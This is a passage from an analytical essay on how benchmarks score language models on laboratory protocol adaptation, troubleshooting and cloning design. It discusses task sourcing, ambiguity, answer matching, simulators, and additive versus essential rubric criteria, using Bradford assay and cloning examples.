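| Procedure specification and adaptation | 14 | 9.4% | "Rewrite this cuvette procedure for a 96-well plate." |
| Quantitative formulation | 6 | 4.0% | "How much dye concentrate and water do I need for 96 wells?" |
| Follow-up experiment | 4 | 2.7% | "What should I run next to find out whether the buffer is interfering?" |

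Only 14 of the tasks mainly ask the model to adapt a procedure and specify the new steps in enough detail for someone to carry them out, which is surprisingly few for a benchmark of "protocol modification". With 14 tasks, going from no credit to full credit on one of them raises a model's average by about seven points, so the average is only a rough guide to how well the model adapts protocols.

The number understates how much adaptation the benchmark contains, because it classifies each task by the demand with the most weight in its rubric, and a task can have others. Many plan audits probably depend on the same downstream effects as an adaptation. But it's easier to notice that someone else's plan lacks a new standard curve than to write a complete plan from scratch, so a good score on audits doesn't show that a model can write one.

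### The case for recovered changes

Sivakumar and colleagues believe that recovered changes are more realistic than invented ones. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A test of whether a model is useful in the laboratory should contain the kinds of changes scientists really make, in something like the real proportions.
2. Those changes depend on the reagents and instruments that scientists have and on their earlier results.
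3. An expert who invents a task doesn't face these limits, so the task may not reflect them.
4. A modified protocol records what a scientist did when faced with such limits.
5. Tasks based on modified protocols are therefore closer to real work.

The claim that scientists' circumstances shape their changes is hard to dispute. The claim about experts who invent tasks is plausible, but Sivakumar and colleagues don't test it. Someone could test it by comparing how often each kind of constraint occurs in invented tasks and in modified protocols. The approval of LifeSciBench's reviewers isn't enough to confirm or refute it, because each task can look realistic even if the set contains far too many of one kind.

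There is more reason to doubt that a modified protocol records a response to real limits. A scientist may wait ten minutes for the Bradford colour to develop only because a former supervisor always did. Five minutes would work equally well, and a question that required ten would give credit for a habit. Benchling says it has learned to separate "idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning", and the reviewers checked that the differences were meaningful. This partly answers the doubt, but neither the post nor the paper explains how to tell the two apart. Anyone can check the ten minutes against the manual. A change from 4 µl of sample to 10 µl is much harder to judge, because it could be a habit, a way to get a stronger signal or the result of not having a small pipette.

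Another problem is that two versions of a protocol show what changed but often not why. The question writer then has to supply a reason, so the constraint is partly invented after all. Reviewers can judge whether the reason makes scientific sense, but they can't know whether it was the scientist's own. Sivakumar and colleagues don't address this. A question with a sensible constraint and a sound answer key still works whatever the scientist was thinking, but the claim that the constraint came from practice is weaker. The obvious remedy is to ask the scientist who made the change.

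The wording of the question is also new, although the benchmark's builders phrased it as a scientist might. K-Bench has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Brueckner and colleagues built it from the first messages of 178 real sessions with a scientific AI service, kept word for word with any attached files, but they have no record of an answer that worked. They see both K-Bench and BenchBench-Protocol as giving up a clean answer key to stay close to real work.

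The most damaging objection is that Sivakumar and colleagues chose their tasks to be hard. They concede that the scores may not reflect how models handle the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work. But if the benchmark leaves out many of these adjustments, its proportions can't match those of real work. The argument then supports only the narrower conclusion that the set is unlikely to contain changes nobody would ever make, because each task starts from something a scientist did. This is a real advantage over inventing tasks, but it is little evidence of how often a model would be right in routine laboratory work.

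### How much to tell the test-taker

Whether a constraint is invented or recovered, the author has to decide how much of it to state. Here are three ways to ask about the plate reader:

| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "How do I run this Bradford protocol in a plate?" | Under-specified: the test-taker has to guess which pipettes the laboratory owns, how concentrated the samples are and what is in the buffer |
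| "Light travels a shorter distance through a well than through a cuvette. Can I still use my old standard curve?" | Over-specified: the question points out the trap and practically answers itself |
| "I have a plate reader, 96-well plates, pipettes that go down to 10 µl, and 20 samples at about 0.8 mg/ml in a plain salt buffer. How should I run this protocol?" | The test-taker has the facts but must work out what follows from them |

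A good answer can lose points when the question is under-specified. If a model's answer is based on a laboratory with a small pipette, it will suggest 4 µl of sample. This volume keeps the original ratio, so 0.8 mg/ml stays within the linear range and the samples need no dilution. The advice is sound for that laboratory, but it loses points if the key requires a dilution.

Test builders disagree about whether to allow ambiguity. Sivakumar and colleagues removed ambiguous questions, while Liu and colleagues left some ambiguity in on purpose, because people rarely write precise requests and a useful model has to make justified recommendations from incomplete information. The K-Bench requests support the claim that people rarely write precisely. In the shortest quarter of them, the median length was 96 bytes, about one sentence. Ambiguity is fair if the key rewards a model for stating its assumptions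 and following them through, but not if it rewards one particular guess.

Over-specification is easier to overlook, because the author knows the answer and may not notice the hints. For example, the task about four colours asks what the test-taker would propose "if you would not approve that panel", which suggests that something is wrong with it. Even the third wording in the table has a mild hint, since nobody would mention the smallest pipette unless it mattered. A task can be detailed without giving away the answer. The Golden Gate task has many exact requirements, but the test-taker still has to derive every sequence.

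One way to avoid both faults is to attach an inventory of the laboratory's equipment and reagents, most of it irrelevant. The test-taker then has all the facts without being told which ones matter. Some laboratory software already uses this kind of information. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic system for biology experiments that looks for constraints in the user's request and in any laboratory documents, then translates the protocol into a fixed list of 13 operations that the laboratory's machines can perform. In one example, the system was told only to change the cells' growth medium every other day, and it left the volume blank instead of making one up. A written test could similarly give credit to a model that identifies the missing fact and explains how the procedure depends on it.

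### When a scientist would ask first

An experienced colleague asked the under-specified question in person would probably reply with another question, such as "What's in your buffer?" A model can't do this in LifeSciBench or BenchBench-Protocol, because it gets one message and its response is final. Liu and colleagues defend the single turn as the current standard and a way to isolate performance on self-contained problems, though they accept that longer exchanges are arguably closer to real use. Sivakumar and colleagues note that scientists usually clarify their limits on reagents, instruments and time during a conversation, and that models might do better if they could ask.

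A single-turn test therefore can't measure whether a model can identify the information it is missing. An answer that consists only of a question about the buffer will score badly, while one based on an unstated but correct assumption about the buffer can get full marks. The safest strategy is a conditional answer, with one procedure for samples that contain detergent and another for samples that don't. This works for one unknown, but three unknowns with two possibilities each make eight cases, more than a scientist would want to read.

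In a longer test, a second language model could play the scientist, using a fact sheet about the laboratory. The key would then give credit for asking about facts that change the procedure, and perhaps deduct points for irrelevant questions. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest testing in future whether models can draw out what a user wants from an incomplete request. However, the simulated scientist could give a wrong answer or volunteer too much, which might lower or raise the score regardless of how well the tested model performed.

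### Benchling's protocol test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic uses another Benchling-made test in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The card for Claude Opus 5 describes two protocol tests. In the "troubleshooting" variant, the model has to detect and fix errors in protocols. In the "understanding" variant, which Benchling created, it has to extend an online protocol in additional directions. The models had tools for running commands, editing files and searching the web.

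Anthropic repeated both tests in its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and added models from OpenAI and Google. These are the scores from the two cards:

| Model | Troubleshooting, Opus 5 card | Troubleshooting, later card | Understanding, Opus 5 card | Understanding, later card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 70.2% | – | 77.2% |
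| Claude Mythos 5 | 66.7% | 66.6% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.1% | 61.1% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 62.3% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.6% | – | 62.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 56.4% | – | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 58.1% | – | 52.8% |

The two tests rank the models differently. Opus 5 scores highest on understanding, but on troubleshooting it is nine points behind Mythos 5.1 and slightly behind Sonnet 5. Fixing a protocol and extending one may be partly separate skills, which would be a good reason to report error items and constraint items separately. The difference could also come from the questions or the grading, but the cards don't describe either in enough detail to tell. They don't give the number of questions or a sample question for either test.

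Anthropic removed external network access from the understanding test for the later card and attributes the small changes in score to this. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 each gained 1.6 points, and Sonnet 5's score stayed the same. Changes this small could be chance, but nothing suggests the models had relied on finding answers online.

The understanding test and BenchBench-Protocol were both made by Benchling and both start from existing protocols, but their scores aren't interchangeable. Opus 5 gets about 80% on one and 59% on the other, and it isn't clear from the cards whether the understanding questions came from changes scientists had made. Extending a protocol is also broader than working under a constraint. For example, someone can add a new measurement to the end of a Bradford assay while following every original step. A model that does this well may still fail when the cuvette spectrophotometer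 is missing.

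## Deciding what counts as correct when many answers are valid

A laboratory with only a plate reader can adapt the Bradford assay in at least two good ways, but an answer key usually lists one. The scorer has to decide whether a response is one of many valid answers, most of which nobody has written down.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem formally. A question has a set of correct answers, A, and the scorer must decide whether a model's response, R, belongs to A. If A has one member, a program can compare R with it, but nobody can list every member when there are many, so most scoring methods replace the membership question with an easier one.

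This formulation assumes that every response is either correct or not, which is sometimes doubtful for protocols. For example, some plate readers estimate the depth of liquid in a well and correct the absorbance for it. If the scientist keeps the original ratio of sample to dye, dividing the plate's absorbance by 0.6 gives the cuvette's, and the old cuvette curve then gives about the right concentration. Many scientists would still run new standards because the correction introduces its own error, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether to accept an answer that reuses the old curve.

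### Two ways to misjudge an answer

A scorer can reject a valid answer or accept an invalid one. Suppose the samples contain about 0.4 mg/ml of protein in a plain buffer, so both of the earlier plate adaptations work. This table shows how a strict scorer and a lenient one would treat three answers:

| Answer | Valid? | Strict scorer: must match "4 µl of sample, 200 µl of dye, new standard curve" | Lenient scorer: must shrink the volumes and measure at 595 nm |
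|---|---|---|---|
| 4 µl + 200 µl, new curve in the plate | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 10 µl + 200 µl, new curve in the plate | Yes | Wrongly rejects | Accepts |
| 4 µl + 200 µl, old cuvette curve | No | Rejects | Wrongly accepts |

A scorer lowers a model's score when it rejects valid answers and raises it when it accepts invalid ones. If a fraction p of the model's answers are valid, and the scorer rejects a fraction f of the valid answers and accepts a fraction g of the invalid ones, the reported score is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

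Suppose a model gives valid answers to 60 of 100 questions, and the scorer rejects 20% of valid answers and accepts 30% of invalid ones. It wrongly rejects 12 answers and wrongly accepts 12, so the reported score of 60% is correct even though the scorer misjudged 24 answers. The same scorer would give 75% to a model with 90 valid answers, reducing its real 30-point lead over the first model to 15 points, and only 80% to a model whose answers were all valid.

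The errors may also affect some models more than others. The strict scorer in the table would penalise a model that usually recommends 10 µl of sample, but not an equally good model that usually recommends 4 µl.

### Narrowing the question

One remedy is to ask a question with only one valid answer. In ProtocolQA2, Laurent and colleagues end the prompt by asking for a single important error. The model must give one answer, so the grader only has to check whether it named the right error.

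However, a question that asks for one error can still have more than one valid answer. As with the blue blank in the egg-white example, it also has to exclude other faults that would produce the same result.

A question writer can narrow a constraint item too. Instead of asking how to run the Bradford assay in a plate, the writer could ask, "With 4 µl of sample and 200 µl of dye in each well, what else must the scientist prepare before converting the readings to concentrations?" The answer is a new set of standards in the same plate, and a grader can mark it in seconds. But this wording supplies the volumes and hints that something is missing. Multiple choice narrows the question further by listing possible answers.

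Narrowing therefore suits error items better, since naming the one cause of a failed experiment is still diagnosing it. Answering the narrowed plate question no longer involves adapting a protocol.

### Matching an answer to the reference

Another remedy is to leave the question open and judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. Li and colleagues score repairs this way. A repair gets 2 points if it fully resolves the defect and is scientifically consistent with the reference, 1 if it has a minor omission or inaccuracy, and 0 if it leaves the defect in place or introduces a substantive error.

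This method worked very well when Chandak and colleagues tested it on mathematics questions, where a program could establish which answers were correct. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The model DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 when it only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference. A model with a few thousandths as many parameters scored 0.97 on the matching task.

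These results don't carry over to every protocol question. All correct answers to such a mathematics question are equivalent, even if they look different. For the questions outside mathematics, Chandak and colleagues require that someone could infer the reference answer, or a paraphrase of it, from the question alone. The two plate versions of the Bradford assay aren't paraphrases of each other, because their ratios and linear ranges differ. A more capable judge wouldn't solve this problem, because if its only task is to decide whether the two procedures are equivalent, it should conclude that they aren't and reject a valid answer.

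Li and colleagues allow repairs that differ from the reference in "wording or local presentation". For example, an answer can have "read the absorbance at 595 nm" where the reference has "set the spectrophotometer to 595 nm". It is less clear how a judge should score an answer that switches to an assay that tolerates a detergent when the reference removes the detergent from the buffer.

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of tests on understanding video, warns that a model can identify the right event and still lose credit for describing it in different words from the reference answer. The study had an LLM judge rate written answers from 0 to 100 against the reference. On a typical version of the tests, about 80% of the answers got a rating between the two extremes, so the results depended on where the researchers set the pass mark. With a higher pass mark, the test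 wrongly rejects more answers and wrongly accepts fewer.

Chandak and colleagues suggest giving the judge a list of correct solutions. A key for the plate question could list 4 µl with 200 µl, 10 µl with 200 µl, and the 5 µl with 250 µl from Bio-Rad's manual. This would help, but the list would never be complete because volumes vary continuously.

A test builder can list the requirements that any valid answer must meet, such as running the standards in the same plate as the samples, and score each requirement separately instead of comparing whole answers. Both good Bradford adaptations then pass and the bad one fails. However, experts have to think of the requirements in advance, and a grader still has to judge whether the answer meets them.

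### Running the answer through a verifier

A *verifier* is a program that checks an answer by computing or simulating its result. It doesn't compare the answer with another answer, so it can accept a solution that nobody anticipated.

Primer design shows why this is useful. PCR copies the stretch of DNA between two short pieces called primers, and a scientist can usually choose from many pairs. If each primer can be 18 to 25 letters long and start at any of 50 positions, there are 400 candidates on each side and 160,000 possible pairs. Many would work poorly, but no answer key could list all the good ones. Laurent and colleagues therefore wrote a verifier for LABBench2 that simulates the PCR with the primers the model proposes.

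LABBench2 also has 14 questions that ask for a complete plan for *molecular cloning*, the routine work of joining pieces of DNA and copying the result in cells. The model writes its plan in a simple formal language, and a program then checks each component and simulates the whole procedure.

*BenchBench-Cloning*, which Benchling released in October 2026, applies the idea on a larger scale. Its 50 protocol-development tasks come from real laboratory notebooks. Each asks for a particular plasmid, a small circle of DNA. In one example, the scientist wants to replace a green fluorescent protein with a red one and change a single amino acid in the protein attached to it. Scoring works as follows:

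1. The model receives the request, sequence files for up to eight starting plasmids, and notes on the materials. It also gets analysis software and the documentation for 42 laboratory operations, such as PCR, cutting DNA with enzymes and joining the pieces.
2. It writes a protocol using those operations.
3. The simulator carries out the operations in order, so each step works on what the earlier steps produced.
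4. The protocol passes if every operation is valid and the last step leaves one isolated product whose sequence matches a hidden target. A wrong sequence fails, and so does a mixture that the protocol doesn't separate.

An answer doesn't have to follow the scientist's own route. One model could cut the starting plasmids with enzymes and join the pieces, while another could copy the pieces by PCR and assemble them through overlapping ends. Both pass if they end with the same plasmid.

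In *BenchBench-Cloning*, eight AI systems each attempted every task ten times. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 27.0% of its attempts and solving 36 of the 50 tasks (72%) at least once. If every attempt had the same 27% chance of success, ten attempts would solve about 96% of the tasks. The real figure is lower because the tasks vary widely in difficulty. Astra solved two of them on every attempt and never solved 14 others.

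### What the simulator's rules leave out

A protocol that passes in the simulator could still fail in the laboratory. *BenchBench-Cloning* acknowledges that the simulator can't capture every variation in reagents, handling and cell growth. The pass-or-fail score also doesn't account for time or cost, so a roundabout protocol that passes gets the same score as a short one.

The simulator could also reject protocols that would work in a real lab. For example, DNA with a high proportion of the letters G and C is hard to copy. In the simulator, PCR always fails above a certain proportion, but scientists can often get it to work with additives. The benchmark gives the model this limit, so a model that ignores it has broken a stated rule of the task, even though its protocol might have worked in a real experiment.

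This matters for the scores because most failures came from rules about primers. Astra's 365 failed attempts stopped for these reasons:

| First problem that stopped the protocol | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Primer design | 246 |
| The final tube didn't contain a single product | 92 |
| The simulator couldn't read the protocol | 13 |
| A laboratory step failed | 9 |
| Wrong sequence | 5 |

Common primer problems were pairs that stick to each other and pairs that need very different temperatures. These problems are real, but at the bench they are often matters of degree, and a simulator has to set a cutoff. Nobody tried Astra's rejected primers in a laboratory. If one in ten of the 246 protocols rejected for their primers would have worked, Astra's true success rate would be about 32%, assuming that all the protocols that passed would work too. The simulator reports only the first blocking error,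 so the results don't show how many of the 246 had other faults.

In the same benchmark's 15 construct-design tasks, the model decides which pieces of DNA an experiment needs, and programs check the sequences and the plan for making them. A review of the 600 attempts found 27 that the programs had wrongly failed. In 17 of these, the model's record only needed to be rewritten in another form, without changing any values.

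Five of the 27 then failed the LLM judge that also scores some of these tasks. The other 22 make up 13% of the final passes, so without the review, about one in eight successes would have been counted as a failure. All the reported corrections change a fail to a pass, so they don't show how often the programs accepted a bad plan.

### Why most bench procedures have no such simulator

Cloning suits simulation because its result can be written as a sequence of letters. A cutting enzyme recognises a particular sequence, PCR copies the stretch between two primers, and another enzyme joins matching ends. A program can apply these rules to text and compare the product with the target. Scientists can already do this with software such as *pydna*, a Python package for writing a cloning strategy as code, then simulating and checking it.

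For most laboratory procedures, no program can reliably work out the result from the written steps. How many cells survive freezing, or how cleanly a protein separates from other proteins, depends on temperatures, the age of the reagents and the skill of the person doing the work.

Someone could still write a small verifier for the Bradford assay using Beer's law. It would take the volumes, light path and choice of standards from an answer and calculate the concentration the scientist would report for a 0.4 mg/ml sample. An answer would pass if the result were within 10% of the true value. Both good plate adaptations would give 0.40 and pass. The same adaptations used with the old cuvette curve would give 0.24 or 0.58 and fail.

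But the program would also pass an answer that mixed 0.4 µl of sample with 20 µl of dye, as long as the standards were treated the same way. Few pipettes can measure 0.4 µl accurately, and 20 µl barely covers the bottom of a well. The author could add a minimum volume, then a rule about detergents, then one about the linear range. But each rule would only catch a failure the author had thought of, and a written list of requirements has the same weakness.

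Simulators for laboratory robots can check whether a machine is able to carry out its instructions, but not whether those instructions match the intended experiment. Li and colleagues therefore score the two separately. For tasks that machines could do, LabCompiler's code passed the devices' checks 63.3% of the time. LLM judges gave the code 53.8 out of 100 for preserving the intended experiment, counting missing code as zero.

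The need for a verifier also limits which questions a test can include. Brueckner and colleagues note that RealClawBench, a set of 281 tasks from software developers' sessions with AI agents, includes only tasks for which its builders could write a verifier. A protocol test built in the same way would contain many questions on cloning and very few on cell culture. K-Bench avoids this limit by not using a verifier, so its scores depend entirely on the judgement of language models.

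Laurent and colleagues list the scoring of tasks with "multiple valid plans or partially correct approaches" as future work. They already have verifiers for cloning, so the gap is mostly in tasks like protocol troubleshooting, where they still rely on a single reference answer. In a post announcing LABBench2, they say they also want to move evaluation into the physical laboratory. Running the proposed protocol would be the most convincing check, but it takes time and materials for every answer, and a sound protocol can fail because of a mistake at the bench.

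### An answer that lists five fixes

Suppose a model responds to the blue blank in the egg-white example with five fixes: leave out the detergent, buy fresh dye, change the pipette tips, clean the cuvette and check the pH. The reference answer is on the list, so a judge looking for a match might accept the response. But the response doesn't identify which fix is needed.

A prompt that asks for one error helps only if the scorer enforces that limit, for instance by counting only the first suggestion. The LabCompiler scale doesn't settle how to score an answer that makes five suggestions, because following all five would resolve the defect but waste several hours.

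A list can still be a good answer. Sivakumar and colleagues define troubleshooting as finding the probable causes and then either the correction or a test that distinguishes between them. By that definition, "First mix plain water with the dye; if it stays brown, suspect the buffer" is a good start when the question doesn't give enough information to identify the cause. A fair scorer would credit the test and a sensible order, but not the length of the list.

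Running one protocol at a time through a verifier prevents a model from getting credit for listing several and having one work, but the problem returns when researchers count the best of ten attempts. Astra's 72% is like the score of a model that lists ten protocols and is graded on whichever one works in the simulator. A scientist without the simulator would need another way to find the working protocol.

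### A sound answer that differs from the scientist's

In BenchBench-Protocol, the rubric comes from the change a scientist made to the protocol. Suppose the scientist used 10 µl of sample and the model recommends 4 µl. A rubric that requires 10 µl would wrongly reject the model's answer, while one that requires a new standard curve would give both volumes the same score.

Sivakumar and colleagues report that models do worse on tasks that depend on what an expert would consider the "most likely" or "best" approach. They suggest that the models lack tacit knowledge, which scientists acquire through practice. This is plausible, but models would also do worse if these tasks had several good answers and the rubrics favoured the one the scientist chose. Expert reviewers approved the rubrics, which makes this second explanation less likely. Sivakumar and colleagues didn't measure human performance.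 A stronger check would be to have other scientists answer the questions without seeing the rubrics. If good scientists also lost points, the rubrics would be too narrow.

Some questions avoid the problem of multiple valid answers by asking what somebody did. In another part of LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues name a study that a panel of medical experts excluded from a review and ask for the panel's justification. The panel's justification is on record, but a model that finds a different, equally serious flaw gets no credit, although it may have judged the study just as well.

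The cloning simulator handles this case best. Its tasks come from scientists' notebooks, but a model can pass using a completely different method from the scientist's.

### An answer that does more than the question asked

One construct-design task in *BenchBench-Cloning* asks for the smallest set of DNA constructs that can resolve a discrepancy between experimental results. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed eight constructs in every attempt and failed a check for minimality. Most of the other systems proposed four and passed.

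The larger set might well have resolved the discrepancy, but it would have required twice as many constructs. Rejecting it was correct because the question asked for the smallest set. Without that condition, the same check would have been unfair. Passing this one task every time would have raised Astra's construct-design score from 42.7% to 49.3%.

Another task in the benchmark, on how cells continue making a protein after a stop signal, also asks for the smallest set of constructs, but the answers make the opposite mistake and leave out one that is needed. Of 39 proposed sets, 38 included the four most obvious constructs, correctly built. None included the fifth, a control that separates two possible explanations for the result. A scorer therefore has to know which constructs the experiment needs, and can't simply reward or penalise extra material.

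Matching an answer to a reference gives little guidance on advice the reference doesn't mention. If a model adapts the Bradford assay correctly and also recommends measuring each sample three times, the extra advice is harmless and often wise. If it also recommends heating the samples, which could make some of the protein clump, the addition spoils an otherwise correct answer. A judge who only checks for the reference's main points would accept both answers.

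### An answer that rejects the premise

Sometimes the best response is that the question is mistaken. In the earlier example, the change from 595 to 600 nm was harmless, so a knowledgeable test-taker asked to name the error would answer that there isn't one. A prompt that requires the test-taker to name one error doesn't allow that answer, and a judge comparing it with the reference would mark it wrong.

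Ambiguity items raise a similar problem. Li and colleagues designed LabCompiler to leave an ambiguity for a person to resolve when the protocol doesn't contain enough evidence, but their scale gives 0 to a repair that leaves the defect unresolved. If "add 500 µl of buffer" has become "add an appropriate amount" and nothing else in the protocol indicates the volume, the sensible response is to ask the scientist, but the rule as written would give that response 0 and a lucky guess 2.

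The 50 cloning tasks are safer in this respect because each has a reference protocol that produces the target in the simulator. An answer claiming that the plasmid can't be built from the supplied materials is therefore wrong, at least by the simulator's rules. For other procedures, a test builder could include some items with deliberately false premises and give credit for pointing them out. The remaining items would need sound premises, or a model could score well by objecting to every item.

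A scorer also has to separate scientific objections from refusals to help. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Gemini 4 Argon refused 104 of its 500 protocol-development attempts, and each refusal counted as a failure. It passed 15.2% of all attempts, but 19.2% of those it didn't refuse. In a June 2026 run of the cloning questions from Laurent and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 28.6% after declining about 40% of the questions on biosecurity grounds. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for measuring how often a model will help, but it understates how well the model can plan a cloning experiment.

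## Writing and weighting expert rubrics

A rubric divides the judgment of whether an answer is correct into several *criteria*, each stating something a good answer should do. The grader judges how fully the answer meets each criterion, usually by picking from a few *levels*, and the criterion's *weight* sets how much it counts. Some rubrics also deduct points for mistakes.

### From an answer to a score

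In BenchBench-Protocol, a criterion earns 2 for full credit, 1 for partial credit or 0 for none. Sivakumar and colleagues kept the scale this coarse to make the LLM judge's scores more stable. They multiply each level by the criterion's weight, add up the results, and divide by the most an answer could have earned:

score = Σ(weight × level) / Σ(weight × 2)

Suppose a rubric for the plate-reader version of the Bradford assay has four criteria with weights 3, 3, 2 and 1. A model generates a protocol for mixing 4 µl of sample with 200 µl of dye, measuring at 595 nm, and reading the results off the old cuvette curve. The protocol includes a note that very concentrated samples may need diluting, but it gives no concentration limit.

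| Criterion | Weight | Level | Points earned | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales the volumes to fit a well | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Runs new standards in the plate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Keeps the samples within the plate's linear range | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Measures at or near 595 nm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | | 10 | 18 |

The answer scores 10/18, or 0.56. But a scientist who followed it would report 0.24 mg/ml for a sample that contains 0.4.

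Suppose another model writes only, "Use a few microlitres of sample with 200 µl of dye, and run new standards in the plate." It gets partial credit for the volumes, full credit for the standards and nothing for the rest, so it scores 9/18, or 0.50. A scientist who otherwise followed the original protocol would get about 0.4 mg/ml, which is right, yet this answer scores lower than the one that fails.

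### Essential criteria

This happens because the scoring is *additive*, meaning that points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another. In the laboratory, doing one step correctly often doesn't make up for an error in another. For example, measuring at the right wavelength doesn't correct a curve made for a different light path.

Giving the new standards a heavier weight is of limited help. To lower the first answer's score to 0.25, the author would have to raise that weight from 3 to 14, which would be 70% of the total and leave the other criteria hardly mattering.

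The alternative is to mark some criteria as *essential*, so that an answer that misses any of them fails regardless of its points. The points can still rank the answers that pass. A reasonable test is whether missing that criterion alone would ruin the experiment. New standards and smaller volumes (5 ml won't fit in a well) meet this test, but advice to measure every sample three times doesn't.

Essential criteria make mistakes in the rubric have a larger effect on scores. For example, an answer that used the old curve with a plate reader's depth correction might be acceptable. If the rubric wrongly penalized it, the answer would lose a third of its points under additive scoring, but it would fail outright if the criterion were essential. The judge's mistakes also have a larger effect. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each criterion, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless answer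 will pass four essential criteria only 81% of the time. It therefore makes sense to have few essential criteria and to have several experts check them.

### What a pass means in LifeSciBench

LifeSciBench reports a score and a pass rate for each model. Liu and colleagues calculate the score by dividing the points an answer earns by the points available, then averaging over the tasks. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of its task's points.

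| Model | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

The two figures can give different impressions of the same model. GPT-Rosalind earned more than half the points on average but passed little more than a third of the time. On 109 of the 750 tasks, it earned at least half the points but passed in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. The pass rate also makes differences between models look larger. GPT-Rosalind's score is 11% higher than GPT-5.5's, but its pass rate is 40% higher.

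A pass does not guarantee that an answer has everything essential, because the pass rule is only a cut-off on the same additive score. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), the announcement of the benchmark, nevertheless calls the figure an "exact pass rate". Missing a criterion guarantees a fail only if that criterion carries more than 30% of the points. In the Bradford rubric, the new standards happen to carry 33%, so the answer with the old curve would fail. LifeSciBench has an average of 25 criteria per task, so few of them can carry that much.

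In the Golden Gate cloning task, for example, the rubric adds up to 100 points. Each short overhanging end in a primer is worth 6 points, and listing an overhang separately is worth another 2.5. An answer with one wrong overhang would still earn at least 91 points and pass easily, even though the pieces on either side of that overhang won't join and the scientist won't get the intended DNA.

The effect can be stronger when a question asks for a judgement. Another task describes a mouse experiment and asks whether its results are enough proof of concept for an Alzheimer's drug. Only 5 of the rubric's 72 points are for concluding that they aren't, and the rest are for particular limitations of the experiment. An answer that described every limitation but drew the wrong conclusion would score 93%.

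Readers therefore need to know whether a figure is a score or a pass rate. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported 60.3% on LifeSciBench for the model and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without saying which measure it used. A score of 60.3% would be slightly better than GPT-Rosalind's 0.576, while a pass rate of 60.3% would be much higher than the earlier 36.1%. OpenAI also calls the test "LifeSciBench Gold v1" in a footnote, so the questions may have changed as well.

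### How experts write the criteria

In LifeSciBench, the expert who writes the task also writes its rubric. Liu and colleagues told the experts to make each criterion specific, limit it to one claim or decision, and word it so that a grader could say from the response alone whether the response met it. The experts also had to avoid counting the same requirement twice. These rules are easier to state than to follow, as some faulty Bradford criteria show:

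| Faulty criterion | Problem | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| "Handles calibration appropriately" | Too vague: a judge could accept "calibrate as needed" | "Runs standards in the same plate, with the same volumes as the samples" |
| "Shrinks the volumes and runs new standards" | Two requirements, so it is unclear how to score an answer that meets one | Two criteria, each with its own weight |
| "Uses 10 µl of sample" | Rejects 4 µl, which also works | "Uses volumes that fit the well and that the laboratory's pipettes can measure" |
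| "Says the light path is shorter" and "Explains why plate readings are lower" | Rewards the same knowledge twice | Either of them |

BenchBench-Protocol's criteria come instead from the changes scientists made to published protocols. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, scores one criterion at a time, so a strong opening paragraph is less likely to earn credit for a step the answer never mentions. Each criterion has three levels, which lets the judge give partial credit for incomplete advice such as "dilute if too concentrated"; a yes-or-no criterion would have to accept or reject it. But partial credit makes the average score ambiguous, because 50% could mean that a model met half of the criteria fully or all of them halfway.

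### BioMARS 2.0's deductions

Qiu and colleagues published a third kind of rubric in November 2026 to score the protocols written by BioMARS 2.0, their robotic system for biology. Each protocol is based on a scientific article and gets up to 100 points in five areas:

| Area | Maximum | How the points work |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 30 | Points for each required part of the experiment, minus 2 for each unrelated experiment the protocol adds |
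| Accuracy | 30 | Starts at 30 and loses 1, 2 or 4 for each departure from the source |
| Logic | 20 | Starts at 20 and loses 1, 2 or 3 for each fault, such as steps in the wrong order |
| Structure | 10 | Five criteria, each worth 0 to 2 in half-point steps |
| Detail | 10 | The average share of the source's quantities and settings that the protocol keeps |

No area's score can go below zero, and each defect counts in only one area. The five areas and the deduction sizes are the same for every task, while the list of required parts and details comes from the source article. Software helps with scoring, and experts in the field review its assessments and confirm the final scores.

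With fixed deductions, scores are roughly comparable across tasks, and adding material can lower a score. By contrast, none of the criteria that Liu and colleagues print for their six example tasks has a negative value, although they say criteria can penalise a response.

The deductions are small, however. Suppose the source article describes running standards in the plate, but a generated protocol calls for an old cuvette curve. If the experts treat this as a defect in accuracy, the protocol loses at most 4 points, so it would score at least 96 if it were otherwise perfect. Someone who saw only the score would think the protocol was nearly ready to use. The total deduction is also capped, so after eight of the most serious accuracy errors, a ninth does not lower the score.

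Qiu and colleagues compared BioMARS with FlashRAG, a general toolkit for systems that look up documents before answering. They ran both on 47 tasks with four language models, which produced 376 protocols. BioMARS scored between 86.7 and 94.7 on average, depending on the model, and FlashRAG between 73.8 and 82.0. Most of the difference was in accuracy and detail.

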